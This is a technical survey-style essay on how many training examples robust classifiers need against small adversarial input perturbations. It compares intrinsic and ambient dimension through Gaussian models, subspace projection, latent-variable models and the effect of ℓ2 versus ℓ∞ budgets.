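# Intrinsic versus ambient dimension in the sample cost of robust learning

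## Intrinsic dimension, ambient dimension and the cost of robust learning

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and the usual test of a classifier is how often it errs on new inputs of the same kind. In 2013, two research groups independently described a weakness that this test misses (Gourdeau, 2023, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*). Someone who knows the classifier can often make it mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly, using changes too small for a viewer to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and they call a classifier robust if it still labels them correctly.

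In some mathematical models of data, a single example is enough to train an ordinary classifier, but the number of examples a robust classifier needs grows with the number of input coordinates. Photographs have thousands of coordinates but seem to vary in far fewer independent ways, so it matters a good deal whether the number of examples needed grows with the number of coordinates or only with the number of independent ways the photographs vary.

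### Standard risk, robust risk and sample complexity

Let x be an input, written as a list of d numbers, let y be its correct label, +1 or −1, and let h be a classifier. The standard risk is the probability of an error on a random input:

SR(h) = P( h(x) ≠ y ).

A spam filter that mislabels 2 messages in 100 has a standard risk of 0.02. Now suppose an adversary sees both h and x, and may add to x any perturbation δ whose size, in some agreed norm, does not exceed a budget ε. The robust risk is

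RR(h) = P( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives h(x + δ) ≠ y ).

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, write the risk this way and call the difference RR − SR the boundary risk. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that the adversary can alter to make it wrong. If the adversary can do this to 30 of the 98 messages that the filter handles correctly, the robust risk is 0.32.

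The two norms that matter most are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest entry. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ with pixel values between 0 and 1, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). This budget lets the adversary change all 3,072 pixel values at the same time, each by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. If every value shifts by the full 8 steps, the total change has an ℓ2 length of (8/255)·√3072, or about 1.74, which is about 55 times the length of a single shift.

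The formula for robust risk compares the prediction at x + δ with the label of the original x, which Gourdeau calls the constant-in-the-ball notion. Gourdeau works mostly with the exact-in-the-ball notion, which compares the prediction with the true label at x + δ. The two differ when a permitted change alters the true class, as when a few pen strokes turn a 3 into an 8. The results below use the constant-in-the-ball notion. Experimenters cannot search every δ on real networks, so they run strong attacks and count the failures. The robust accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

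Sample complexity is the number n of training examples a learner needs to reach a given risk. For a target α and a learner that returns h_n after n examples,

n(α) = the smallest n for which RR(h_n) ≤ α with high probability,

and the standard version has SR in place of RR. If a method reaches 10% error after 1,000 images but needs 20,000 to reach 10% robust error, the difference of 19,000 is what Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, call the sample complexity gap.

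### Flat and curved models of low-dimensional data

The ambient dimension d is the number of input coordinates. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set on which the data lie. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off that set. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) credits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with singling out codimension as a key source of adversarial vulnerability.

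The simplest model of such data is linear. A hidden vector z has k entries, a fixed matrix W of full rank has d rows and k columns, and the input is

x = Wz.

With k = 2 and d = 1,000, every input lies on one plane in a thousand-dimensional space, and 998 independent directions are perpendicular to that plane. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses a linear subspace like this as a stand-in for a low-dimensional manifold.

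A manifold can curve, so although it looks like a flat k-dimensional patch near each point, the patch's orientation can change from point to point. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, for which d = 3, k = 2 and the codimension is 1. Photographs of a vase on a turntable under a dimmable lamp are another example. Two numbers, angle and brightness, determine each picture, however many pixels the camera has, and the set of pictures curves through pixel space as the angle changes. Javanmard and Mehrabi study a case between a flat subspace and a general manifold, x = φ(Wz), in which an increasing function φ acts on each coordinate separately and bends the subspace into a curved surface.

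Estimates of how small k is for real images depend on the method used. Most methods use distances to nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional set, the number of points within distance r grows like r^k, so k can be estimated from the distances between a point and its neighbours. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied such an estimator to several data sets and varied the number of neighbours from 3 to 20. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) instead estimates the dimension from a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images.

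| Data set | d | Estimates of k |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 (Pope and colleagues); about 14 (quoted by Javanmard and Mehrabi); about 97 (*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 (Pope and colleagues); about 35 (quoted by Javanmard and Mehrabi); 10 to 20 within one class (Salvatore and colleagues) |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 (Pope and colleagues); about 20 within one class (Salvatore and colleagues) |

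Estimates of k for MNIST differ by a factor of seven or more, and the low ones are suspect because, as Salvatore and colleagues point out for their own nearest-neighbour method, the estimate is too low unless the number of samples is exponential in k. The value of k also changes with resolution. The diffusion-based estimate for MNIST drops from 97 to about 30 when the images are shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. Even 97 is only about an eighth of the ambient dimension of 784, and for ImageNet the ratio of d to k is in the thousands.

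### One sample for accuracy, about √d for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave the result that made dimension an issue. Their model has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud. A fair coin picks the label y, and the input is

x = yθ + noise, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

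The class mean θ has length √d, so its entries have typical size 1. The noise may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), which is much larger than a typical entry of θ when d is large.

One labelled example nevertheless suffices for standard accuracy. Take w = yx from that example and answer +1 whenever the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with a new input is positive. Here w = θ + g, where g is the noise in the training example, and a new positive input is x = θ + g′ with fresh noise g′. Multiplying out,

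⟨w, x⟩ = ‖θ‖² + ⟨θ, g′⟩ + ⟨g, θ⟩ + ⟨g, g′⟩.

The first term equals d. The middle terms have typical size σ√d, and the last has typical size σ²√d, because products of independent noise mostly cancel. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the last term is about c²d, so the first term dominates when c is small. This is why the tolerable noise level scales as the fourth root of d. Each coordinate carries little information, but the signal adds up across all d coordinates while the noise mostly cancels.

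An ℓ∞ adversary undoes the cancellation by shifting each coordinate by ε against the sign of the matching entry of w, which lowers the inner product by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). With one training example and large d, those entries are mostly noise of size about σ, so the loss is roughly εσd. This exceeds the signal, d, once ε passes about 1/σ, which shrinks like d^(−1/4). The error in w was harmless against fresh noise because the two were independent, but the adversary can align its perturbation exactly with that error.

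Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each entry of w to σ/√n and the loss to about εσd/√n. The signal wins again once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d at the top noise level. The theorem makes this precise. For σ up to d^(1/4)/32, the averaged classifier has robust risk of at most 1% with high probability

- from one example, if ε ≤ ¼·d^(−1/4);
- from 64ε²√d examples, if ε lies between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼.

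Could a cleverer method than averaging avoid the cost? Schmidt and colleagues prove that none can, apart from a logarithm. They draw θ itself at random from a standard Gaussian and ask what any learner can know about it after n examples. The best guess is a vector m, the sample average shrunk towards zero, with entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). Given the training set, a new positive input is a Gaussian cloud centred on m, and a new negative input is a cloud of the same shape centred on −m. If no entry of m exceeds ε, the adversary can subtract m from every positive input and add m to every negative one. Both clouds then sit on the origin, nothing distinguishes them, and every classifier errs half the time. The largest of d Gaussian entries exceeds the typical one by a factor of order √(log d), which leads to the bound: whenever

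n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d),

the expected robust risk of any learner is at least ½(1 − 1/d). At noise of order d^(1/4) the right-hand side is of order ε²√d / log d, so the two bounds match up to the logarithm. The adversary in this argument is a weak one, too. It uses a single perturbation per class and does not need to know which classifier it faces.

The theorem establishes a rate of growth, but its constants make it a poor guide to how much data an image classifier needs. At the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = ¼ and σ at its limit of d^(1/4)/32, the upper bound is 222 examples, while the lower bound is 0.00005 of an example, which rules out nothing. At those settings, the lower bound reaches one example when d is around 10¹³.

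A large d also does not always increase the number of examples needed for robustness. In a second model from the same paper, every entry of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, about √d up to a logarithmic factor in the relevant range. But a learner that first rounds each entry to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation with ε < 1, so it needs only one example. An explicit thresholding layer reduced the number of examples that robust training needed on MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

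The same authors' experiments with networks are consistent with the general pattern. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on the worst perturbations an attack can find) fitted the training set completely but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. These experiments show a gap between standard and robust learning, but they don't test how it grows with dimension, because d was fixed in each.

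### Labels, unlabelled data and network size

Discussions of what robustness requires often conflate three quantities that do not necessarily change together. Sample complexity, as defined above, counts labelled examples, which are pairs of an input and its correct label.

Unlabelled examples are usually cheaper than labelled ones. Xiong and colleagues describe two concurrent papers, by Uesato and colleagues and by Carmon and colleagues, that train a classifier on a small labelled set, use it to predict labels for a large unlabelled set, and then train a robust classifier on those predictions. In the Gaussian model, this closes the gap between the number of labels needed for robust learning and for standard learning. However, the number of unlabelled inputs needed still grows with the dimension d, and it is larger than the number of labelled inputs that would be needed without them. Robust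 learning can therefore need few extra labels and still need more data as d grows.

Bounds on network size concern what a network can represent, regardless of the training data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives an upper bound on the size that suffices for zero robust test error. For data on a k-dimensional manifold, this bound is exponential in k rather than in the ambient dimension d. Even if a network of that size exists, identifying it may require an impractically large training set. Computing time is a separate constraint. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* distinguishes the possibility that robust learning needs more samples from the possibility that few samples suffice but the learning is computationally inefficient.

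### Does d become k?

The noise in the Gaussian model spreads in all d directions, so the data have no low-dimensional structure and k equals d. The d in the theorem's √d could therefore be either the intrinsic or the ambient dimension. The same ambiguity remains in more recent work. *Does Order Matter* (2026) sums up earlier theory as showing that bounds on robust generalization depend unavoidably on dimension "unless additional structure is imposed".

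For standard risk, there is good evidence that the number of samples needed depends on k rather than d. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two dog breeds in images generated by a network. They controlled the network's number of free inputs, which is an upper bound on k. With the image size fixed, raising the number of inputs from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples needed to reach a given test error. With the number of inputs fixed at 128, enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little or no effect. They enlarged the images by copying pixels, so the extra coordinates added no information, but the finding agrees with older theory in which the number of samples needed is exponential in k and independent of d.

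That evidence does not carry over to robust risk, because an adversary can move a test image off the manifold on which the data lie. The perturbation can use any of the d − k off-manifold directions, in which the training set contains no examples, and the points it can reach form a tube around the manifold with the full dimension d. But the labels still depend on only k coordinates, and a learner that could recover those coordinates from a perturbed input might ignore most of the perturbation.

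The benefit of replacing the ambient dimension d with the intrinsic dimension k depends on the bound. In the Gaussian model, replacing d = 3,072 with k = 20 would lower √d from 55 to about 4.5, a modest saving. Other estimates put the dimension in the exponent. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) argues heuristically that a learner that does not know where the class boundary runs needs data in every ball of radius ε, which gives a sample size of order log(1/ε)/ε^d. With ε = ½, the factor 1/ε^d has 925 digits for d = 3,072 but is about a million for an exponent of 20. If the data have only k degrees of freedom but the adversary has d, the question is whether k can replace d in such bounds, and what a learner must do to achieve this.

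## Data on a linear subspace and how projection removes the ambient dimension

If the data lie exactly on a linear subspace and the adversary's budget is in the ℓ2 norm, the intrinsic dimension k can completely replace the ambient dimension d in the number of samples needed for robust learning. The learner only has to project each input onto the subspace before classifying it. Projection removes the part of a perturbation orthogonal to the subspace and cannot lengthen the rest. The learner must first find the subspace, which takes few extra samples when the data are noise-free but can require a number that depends on d when they are noisy.

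### The projection lemma

Let V be the k-dimensional subspace that contains the data, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto V, the matrix that sends each point of the input space to the nearest point of V. Take any classifier f, however complicated, and define g(x) = f(Px). Then for every ℓ2 budget ε,

SR(g) = SR(f) and RR(g) ≤ RR(f).

The first part holds because Px = x for every data point. For the second, suppose the adversary can fool g at an input x with label y. Then some δ of length at most ε gives g(x + δ) ≠ y, and

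g(x + δ) = f(Px + Pδ) = f(x + Pδ).

By Pythagoras, ‖δ‖² = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖δ − Pδ‖², so Pδ is at most as long as δ, and the adversary could have used it to fool f at the same x. Therefore, f fails at every input where g fails.

In a simple example, the data lie at +1 and −1 on the horizontal axis of a plane and are labeled by sign. The classifier sign(x₁ + 10x₂) labels both points correctly, but its boundary is nearly parallel to the axis and passes about 0.1 from each point. Projection sets x₂ to zero, which turns the classifier into sign(x₁). The new boundary is vertical and lies at distance 1 from both points, so an adversary needs a perturbation about ten times as long.

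*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves the lemma for subspaces on which the last d − k coordinates are zero. In the ℓ2 norm, the lemma extends to every subspace because rotations preserve length. The paper states the coordinate version for any norm, which is slightly too strong, because the argument needs a norm that does not increase when coordinates are set to zero. All ℓp norms have this property, but the norm max(|a − b|, |b|) on pairs (a, b) does not, since (2, 1) has norm 1 and its projection (2, 0) has norm 2. If the subspace is not aligned with the coordinate axes, projection can also lengthen perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm.

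### From d dimensions to k

Let U be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors that span V. The k numbers Uᵀx describe a data point completely and preserve distances between data points. An adversary with ℓ2 budget ε can shift Uᵀx by any vector of length up to ε, and can do nothing else to a classifier that uses only Uᵀx. The problem in d dimensions is then exactly a problem in k dimensions with the same budget, so any guarantee for the k-dimensional problem carries over. By the lemma, projecting also leaves the best achievable robust risk unchanged.

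For Gaussian classes, the same paper gives that best robust risk exactly. Suppose two equally likely classes have centres μ and −μ and noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. If ε < ‖μ‖, the lowest robust risk against an ℓ2 adversary is

Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The linear rule that minimises the standard risk also attains this value. With ‖μ‖ = 3 and ε = 1, the standard risk is 0.13% and the robust risk 2.3%. (When one class is more common, the two optimal rules have different thresholds, and no classifier minimises both risks.) Neither d nor k appears in the formula, so in this model dimension matters only through the number of examples needed to estimate μ.

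Even when the data aren't Gaussian, the robust error rate on the training set differs from the true robust risk by at most order √(d/n), for all linear classifiers at once. Projection reduces this bound to √(k/n). The number of examples needed to keep the difference below a fixed level then grows with k rather than d, a reduction by a factor of about 154 when d = 3,072 and k = 20.

Without noise, k inputs in general position span V, so 20 such images exactly determine a 20-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. These inputs need no labels. A learner with at least k such inputs among its labelled examples needs no extra data to find V, so d affects only the computing time.

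Some learners don't need to compute P. The averaging classifier from the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues has a weight vector w that is a combination of training inputs, so w lies in V whenever the inputs do. The part of δ perpendicular to V therefore adds nothing to ⟨w, x + δ⟩, and the classifier behaves as if it had projected its input onto V first. The same is true of the maximum-margin classifier, which picks the separating hyperplane farthest from the training points. It is not guaranteed for a network whose weights start at random values off the subspace.

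### What noise off the subspace costs

Real data rarely lie exactly on a subspace. Suppose each input is a point of V plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The inputs can then fall anywhere in the d-dimensional space, and no finite sample determines V exactly.

Projection still makes sense in this model, but the lemma holds only in a weaker form. The off-subspace part of the noise, v, is independent of the label and of the position within V. For each fixed v, the classifier f(Px + v) depends on the input only through Px. An adversary who perturbs only inside V can already raise the error of f to the average robust risk of these classifiers over random v, so at least one of them has a robust risk no higher than that of f. If the off-subspace part did carry information about the label, projection would discard it and could make the classifier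 less accurate.

The usual way to estimate V is principal component analysis, which takes the k directions in which the sample varies most. A rough calculation for k = 1 shows what this costs. Let V be the line along a unit vector u, and let the signal have mean zero and variance λ along it. The method looks for the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix. Applied to u, this matrix gives the average of x⟨x, u⟩ over the sample, which points along u apart from sampling error. In each of the d − 1 perpendicular coordinates the error has typical size σ√(λ + σ²)/√n, so its total length is about σ√((λ + σ²)d/n). The variance along u exceeds the variance in every other direction by λ, and dividing the error by this difference gives the angle θ by which the estimated direction misses u:

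tan²θ ≈ [σ²(λ + σ²)/λ²] · d/n.

For a fixed noise level per coordinate, the number of unlabelled samples needed therefore grows in proportion to d. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, reducing the error to about 6 degrees takes roughly 3,100 samples when d is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and 152,000 when it is the size of an ImageNet image. The growth comes from the total noise, σ²d. If the noise per coordinate shrank so that σ²d stayed fixed, the number of samples needed would hardly depend on d. When k is larger than 1, the direction with the weakest signal is the hardest to estimate.

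An error in estimating P can bring the classes closer together, but it does not make the attack stronger. The estimate P̂ is itself an orthogonal projection, so ‖P̂δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ however inaccurate the estimate is. If θ is the largest angle between V and the estimated subspace, projection multiplies distances between points of V by at least cos θ. Two classes in V that are 2γ apart therefore remain at least 2γ·cos θ apart. Ignoring the noise that remains within the estimated subspace, a robust classifier exists as long as γ·cos θ > ε.

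The learner can thus use a less accurate estimate of the subspace when ε is further below γ. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it can tolerate any error below 60 degrees. With ε = 0.995, the limit is just under 6 degrees. In the CIFAR-sized example, about 93 samples bring the error down to 30 degrees, which reduces the separation between the classes by only 13%.

A lower bound by Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, suggests that the need for more unlabelled examples as d grows is hard to avoid with another method, although the bound concerns a different way of learning a representation. In their setting, some training examples include m extra attributes that the classifier will not see when it is used. The learner first uses unlabelled examples to learn to predict the extra attributes from the d ordinary coordinates, and then learns the label from the prediction. Their example is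 a set of portraits in which hairstyle predicts the face and the predicted face predicts gender.

Let n be the number of labelled examples and N the number that include the extra attributes, with or without a label. In the worst case, the robust risk of any learner exceeds the best possible by at least the order of the smaller of

d/n and m/n + (d + m)/N.

The same bound holds without an adversary. In the second expression, the number of labelled examples depends on the small dimension m, while the number of unlabelled examples still depends on d. With d = 3,072 and m = 20, and ignoring constants, an excess risk of 1% takes about 307,000 labelled examples if the learner ignores the extra attributes. If it uses them, 4,000 labelled and about 618,000 unlabelled examples are enough. The paper also adapts adversarial training to attain the lower bound, using predicted labels for the unlabelled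 examples. The theorem does not cover principal components, so it applies to noisy subspaces only by analogy.

### When the budget almost fills the gap between classes

The Gaussian classes above overlap, so even the best classifier sometimes errs. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study classes that do not overlap. They assume that some linear classifier has zero robust risk at the adversary's budget. That classifier is also perfectly accurate, so a conflict between accuracy and robustness cannot explain any extra examples that robust learning needs here.

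For ordinary learning, the important quantity is what they call the aspect ratio ρ, the diameter of the data divided by the margin. The margin is the largest distance that a separating hyperplane can keep from all the data. A classical result bounds the expected standard risk of the maximum-margin classifier by a constant times ρ²/n, whatever the dimension. Their main theorem shows that robust learning can be much harder. For any ρ above 20, any learner and any n, there is a distribution with aspect ratio at most ρ on which

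expected robust risk ≥ c·d/n,

where c is a constant. Going from d = 100 to d = 10,000 leaves the standard guarantee unchanged but multiplies this lower bound by 100. The result holds for ℓ2, for ℓ∞ and for every other ℓp norm with p > 1.

The difficulty arises when the perturbation budget equals the margin. The hyperplane must then have almost exactly the right orientation, because a small tilt brings some of the data within the budget's distance of it. An orientation in d dimensions has d − 1 degrees of freedom, and only examples close to the margin help to determine it. Standard accuracy requires only that the hyperplane stay within the gap between the classes.

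An earlier argument by Cullina and colleagues also leads to a rate of d/n. VC dimension measures how many different labellings a set of classifiers can produce, and they showed that for robust linear classification it is d + 1, the same as without an adversary. But the worst-case distributions that give this rate may have tiny margins, and ordinary learning could be just as slow on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct distributions with large margins, on which only robust learning is slow.

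The dimension disappears if the budget leaves some room. When a linear classifier could withstand a budget of ε + γ and the adversary has only ε, they give an algorithm with expected robust risk of order

Δ²/(γ²n),

where Δ is the diameter of the data. Halving γ quadruples this bound. The VC dimension separately gives an upper bound of about d/n, up to a logarithm, so the dimension-free bound is the better of the two only when γ exceeds roughly Δ/√d. For data of diameter 10 in 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.18.

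When the data span only k dimensions and the adversary uses the ℓ2 norm, any separating hyperplane with weight vector w can be replaced by one with weight vector Pw. The scores ⟨w, x⟩ on the data do not change, and the norm of Pw is at most that of w, so the new hyperplane is at least as far from every data point. The learner is then choosing among linear classifiers in k dimensions, so the upper bound falls from about d/n to about k/n, and dimensions outside V do not increase the number of samples needed. The lower bound becomes c·k/n, since the hard k-dimensional distributions fit inside V. The distributions behind the original d/n bound must therefore spread over a number of dimensions comparable to d, at least for ℓ2.

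### Latent models and the smallest singular value

After projection, the adversary still has a budget of ε in k dimensions. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely the data are spread there. Javanmard and Mehrabi work this out for their bent-subspace model x = φ(Wz), in which they require φ to have slope at least c > 0. They consider two models of the label:

- In the Gaussian mixture model, the label comes first. It is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise, and z is then Gaussian with mean yμ and variance 1 in each of its k coordinates.
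- In the generalized linear model, z comes first, from a Gaussian centred on zero. The label is +1 with probability f(⟨β, z⟩), where f is an increasing function such as the logistic curve.

In both models the result depends on σ_min(W), the smallest nonzero singular value of W. This is the smallest factor by which W stretches any latent vector, so ‖Wz‖ ≥ σ_min(W)·‖z‖ for every z. If σ_min(W) is small, some change in z that matters for the label produces only a small change in x, which the adversary can imitate or cancel with a small perturbation.

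The argument is short for the mixture model. The classifier with the lowest standard risk first recovers z from x by inverting φ and W, and then compares ⟨μ, z⟩ with a threshold. An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε changes the recovered z by at most ε/(c·σ_min(W)). This is the effective perturbation, and it can shift the score ⟨μ, z⟩ by at most ‖μ‖ times that amount. The adversary therefore succeeds only on inputs whose scores are already that close to the threshold. Within each class the score is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖μ‖, so its density never exceeds 1/(√(2π)·‖μ‖). Multiplying the two, the lengths ‖μ‖ cancel:

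boundary risk ≤ ε / (√(2π)·c·σ_min(W)).

With ε = c = 1, this bound is 4% for σ_min(W) = 10 and 0.4% for σ_min(W) = 100. The robust risk of this classifier is its standard risk plus the boundary risk, and no classifier has a robust risk below the lowest standard risk. The gap between the optimal standard risk and the optimal robust risk is therefore no larger than the bound, and closes as σ_min(W) grows relative to ε. A similar argument works for the generalized linear model.

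As an example, they take φ to be the identity, give each row of W length 1 and make all k nonzero singular values equal. Then σ_min(W) = √(d/k), and for a fixed ε the gap closes as d/k grows. For balanced Gaussian classes with ‖μ‖ = 1, the exact formula gives a standard risk of 15.9% regardless of d and k. The effective budget is ε√(k/d), so at ε = 1 the optimal robust risk is 50% when d = k, 21% when d = 25k and 17% when d = 300k.

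Their simulations with random matrices show the same trend. They fixed d at 300, varied k from 1 to 300 and drew 100 random instances for each setting. In both models, the boundary risk of the optimal classifier fell towards zero as d/k rose.

The gap closes in this example because the signal grows relative to the adversary's budget; a low intrinsic dimension alone would not close it. Each input coordinate keeps roughly the same variance as d grows, so the length of a typical input grows like √d while the budget stays fixed. More and more coordinates carry the same k signals, and the adversary has to alter them all. If the columns of W were perpendicular unit vectors instead, σ_min(W) would equal 1 for every d, and adding coordinates would not help.

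So far the classifier has known W, φ and μ, and sample size has played no part. Javanmard and Mehrabi also study a learner that ignores the latent structure. It fits a linear classifier sign⟨θ, x⟩ by adversarial training, and against an ℓ2 adversary the worst-case loss on an example has the closed form

ℓ(y⟨θ, x⟩ − ε‖θ‖),

where ℓ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss. Suppose φ is the identity, so that the training inputs lie in V. Any component of θ perpendicular to V leaves ⟨θ, x⟩ unchanged on every training example but makes ‖θ‖ larger, which raises the loss. The minimiser has no such component. Adversarial training of a linear classifier thus carries out the projection without ever estimating P.

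They prove that the boundary risk of this classifier also vanishes as σ_min(W) grows relative to ε. The result sets no minimum on n, so once σ_min(W) is large enough, the learner's robust risk is almost equal to its standard risk at any sample size. It therefore needs about as many examples to reach low robust risk as to reach low standard risk. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 showed the boundary risk falling as d/k grew, both for the identity and for three other choices of φ. One of these was tanh, which flattens out and so violates the assumption that φ has slope at least c.

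For a test closer to real images, they fitted mixtures of low-rank Gaussians to the zeros and sixes in MNIST and generated new images from the fitted models, for which the optimal classifier can be computed exactly. For one generated image of a six at each latent dimension k, they raised the ℓ2 budget until an attack succeeded. The required budget was 22.6 for k = 1, 11 for k = 10 and 7 for k = 100. On 1,000 test images at a budget of 12, the boundary risk fell towards zero as k shrank.

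These results agree with the theory, but they are weak evidence about how much perturbation a real classifier could withstand. The first comparison uses only one image for each k. The budgets are also very large, given that two images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart. Finally, the attacks were computed on a separately trained neural network rather than on the optimal classifier, so a better attack might have succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

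Javanmard and Mehrabi caution that although the gap between the lowest standard risk and the lowest robust risk closes, the two risks of a given classifier can stay far apart. Their example is a classifier that uses only the first coordinate of x. If the rows of W have length 1, that coordinate has variance 1 within each class however large d is, and the adversary can always shift it by ε. They give a lower bound on the boundary risk that does not depend on k or d. At ε = 1, this bound is 26%.

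This classifier is already poor, since its standard risk averages 50% over the random choice of μ in the example. But accurate classifiers can have the same problem. Suppose a large component perpendicular to V is added to the best weight vector in V. If the data are noise-free, the predictions on them and the standard risk stay the same. The adversary, however, can now use the added direction, and lengthening the component can bring the robust risk arbitrarily close to 1. Adversarial training removes the component through the term ε‖θ‖, whereas a standard loss is unaffected by it.

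## How the choice of perturbation norm brings the ambient dimension back

Projecting onto the data subspace removes the ambient dimension d for an ℓ2 adversary, because an orthogonal projection never increases a perturbation's ℓ2 norm. CIFAR-10 experiments, however, usually bound perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the adversary change every coordinate slightly at once. When a classifier combines many coordinates into one number, these changes can add up to a total that grows with d, even if the data have only a few degrees of freedom. Whether the total grows with d depends on how the data subspace is oriented relative to the coordinate axes and on how large the signal is in each coordinate.

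### Projecting an ℓp budget

Let V again be the k-dimensional subspace that contains the data, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto V. The effective perturbation is what remains of δ after the classifier has reduced the input to its k coordinates. If those coordinates preserve length, the effective perturbation has the same length as Pδ.

The ℓp norm of δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). For p up to 2, the longest vector that an ℓp budget of ε allows, in the ordinary ℓ2 sense, puts the whole budget into one coordinate and has length ε. For p above 2, the longest vector has d entries of equal size ε/d^(1/p), and its length is ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). Projection can only shorten it, so

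- ‖Pδ‖₂ ≤ ε, if 1 ≤ p ≤ 2;
- ‖Pδ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p)·ε, if p > 2.

With d = 1,024, the factor is 5.7 for p = 4 and 32 for p = ∞. The adversary achieves this factor whenever V contains a vector whose entries all have the same absolute value, because projecting onto V leaves that vector unchanged.

For the ℓ∞ case, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, measure the amplification with the ∞→2 norm of the projection:

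‖P‖∞→2 = the largest value of ‖Px‖₂ over all x whose entries are at most 1 in size.

If a classifier f(Px) is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size up to r, it is also robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to r/‖P‖∞→2, where ‖P‖∞→2 is the largest value of ‖Px‖₂ over vectors x with entries between −1 and 1. For an orthogonal projection of rank k, this norm is between √k and √d. It is at most √d because ‖Px‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d. It is at least √k because, if each entry of x is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of ‖Px‖₂² is the trace of P, which is k, so at least one choice of signs gives ‖Px‖₂ ≥ √k.

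The norm also has a geometric meaning. The length of Px is the largest inner product ⟨v, x⟩ over unit vectors v in V. For a fixed v, the adversary maximises ⟨v, x⟩ by matching the sign of every entry, which gives |v₁| + … + |v_d|, the ℓ1 norm of v. Therefore

‖P‖∞→2 = the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in V.

A unit vector with m equal nonzero entries has an ℓ1 norm of √m, so the largest ℓ1 norm among unit vectors in V is small only if every direction in V is sparse, meaning that it has few large entries. The minimum is √k, which occurs when k of the coordinate axes span V. The maximum is √d, and a single direction in V with d equal entries is enough to reach it, so a low intrinsic dimension does not by itself keep the norm small. A random direction comes close to the maximum, with an ℓ1 norm of about √(2d/π), or 0.8√d, which is 25.5 when d = 1,024.

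On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and k = 20, the longest effective perturbation could range from 0.14 (if 20 pixel values carried all the information) to 1.74.

### Three ways to embed 16 numbers in 1,024 coordinates

Suppose 16 latent values z₁, …, z₁₆ determine each input, and the input has 1,024 coordinates, 64 for each latent value.

In the sparse embedding, the first 16 coordinates equal the latent values and the other 1,008 are zero. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can change each latent value by up to ε. Changing the other 1,008 coordinates has no effect if the classifier ignores them.

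The spread embedding maps each latent value z to a block of 64 coordinates, each equal to z/8. The squares in a block add up to 64·(z/8)² = z², so the embedding preserves Euclidean length. The classifier recovers z by adding up the block and dividing by 8. An adversary who raises all 64 coordinates by ε therefore raises the recovered value by 64ε/8 = 8ε.

In the copied embedding, each of the 64 coordinates equals the full latent value, and the classifier averages them. The ℓ∞ adversary can shift the average by at most ε. An ℓ2 adversary does best by dividing its budget equally among the copies, which shifts each copy, and so the average, by ε/8. Pope and colleagues used an embedding of this kind in their experiments on standard risk when they enlarged images by copying pixels.

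| Embedding | Largest change in a latent value, ℓ∞ budget ε | Largest change in a latent value, ℓ2 budget ε | ‖P‖∞→2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | ε | ε | 4 |
| Spread | 8ε | ε | 32 |
| Copied | ε | ε/8 | 32 |

The spread and copied embeddings use the same subspace and therefore have the same ∞→2 norm, but the signal in the copied embedding is eight times as large. The ∞→2 norm measures the perturbation in units of input length, so it has to be divided by the factor by which the embedding stretches the latent values. The longest effective perturbation is then 4ε for the sparse and copied embeddings and 32ε for the spread one.

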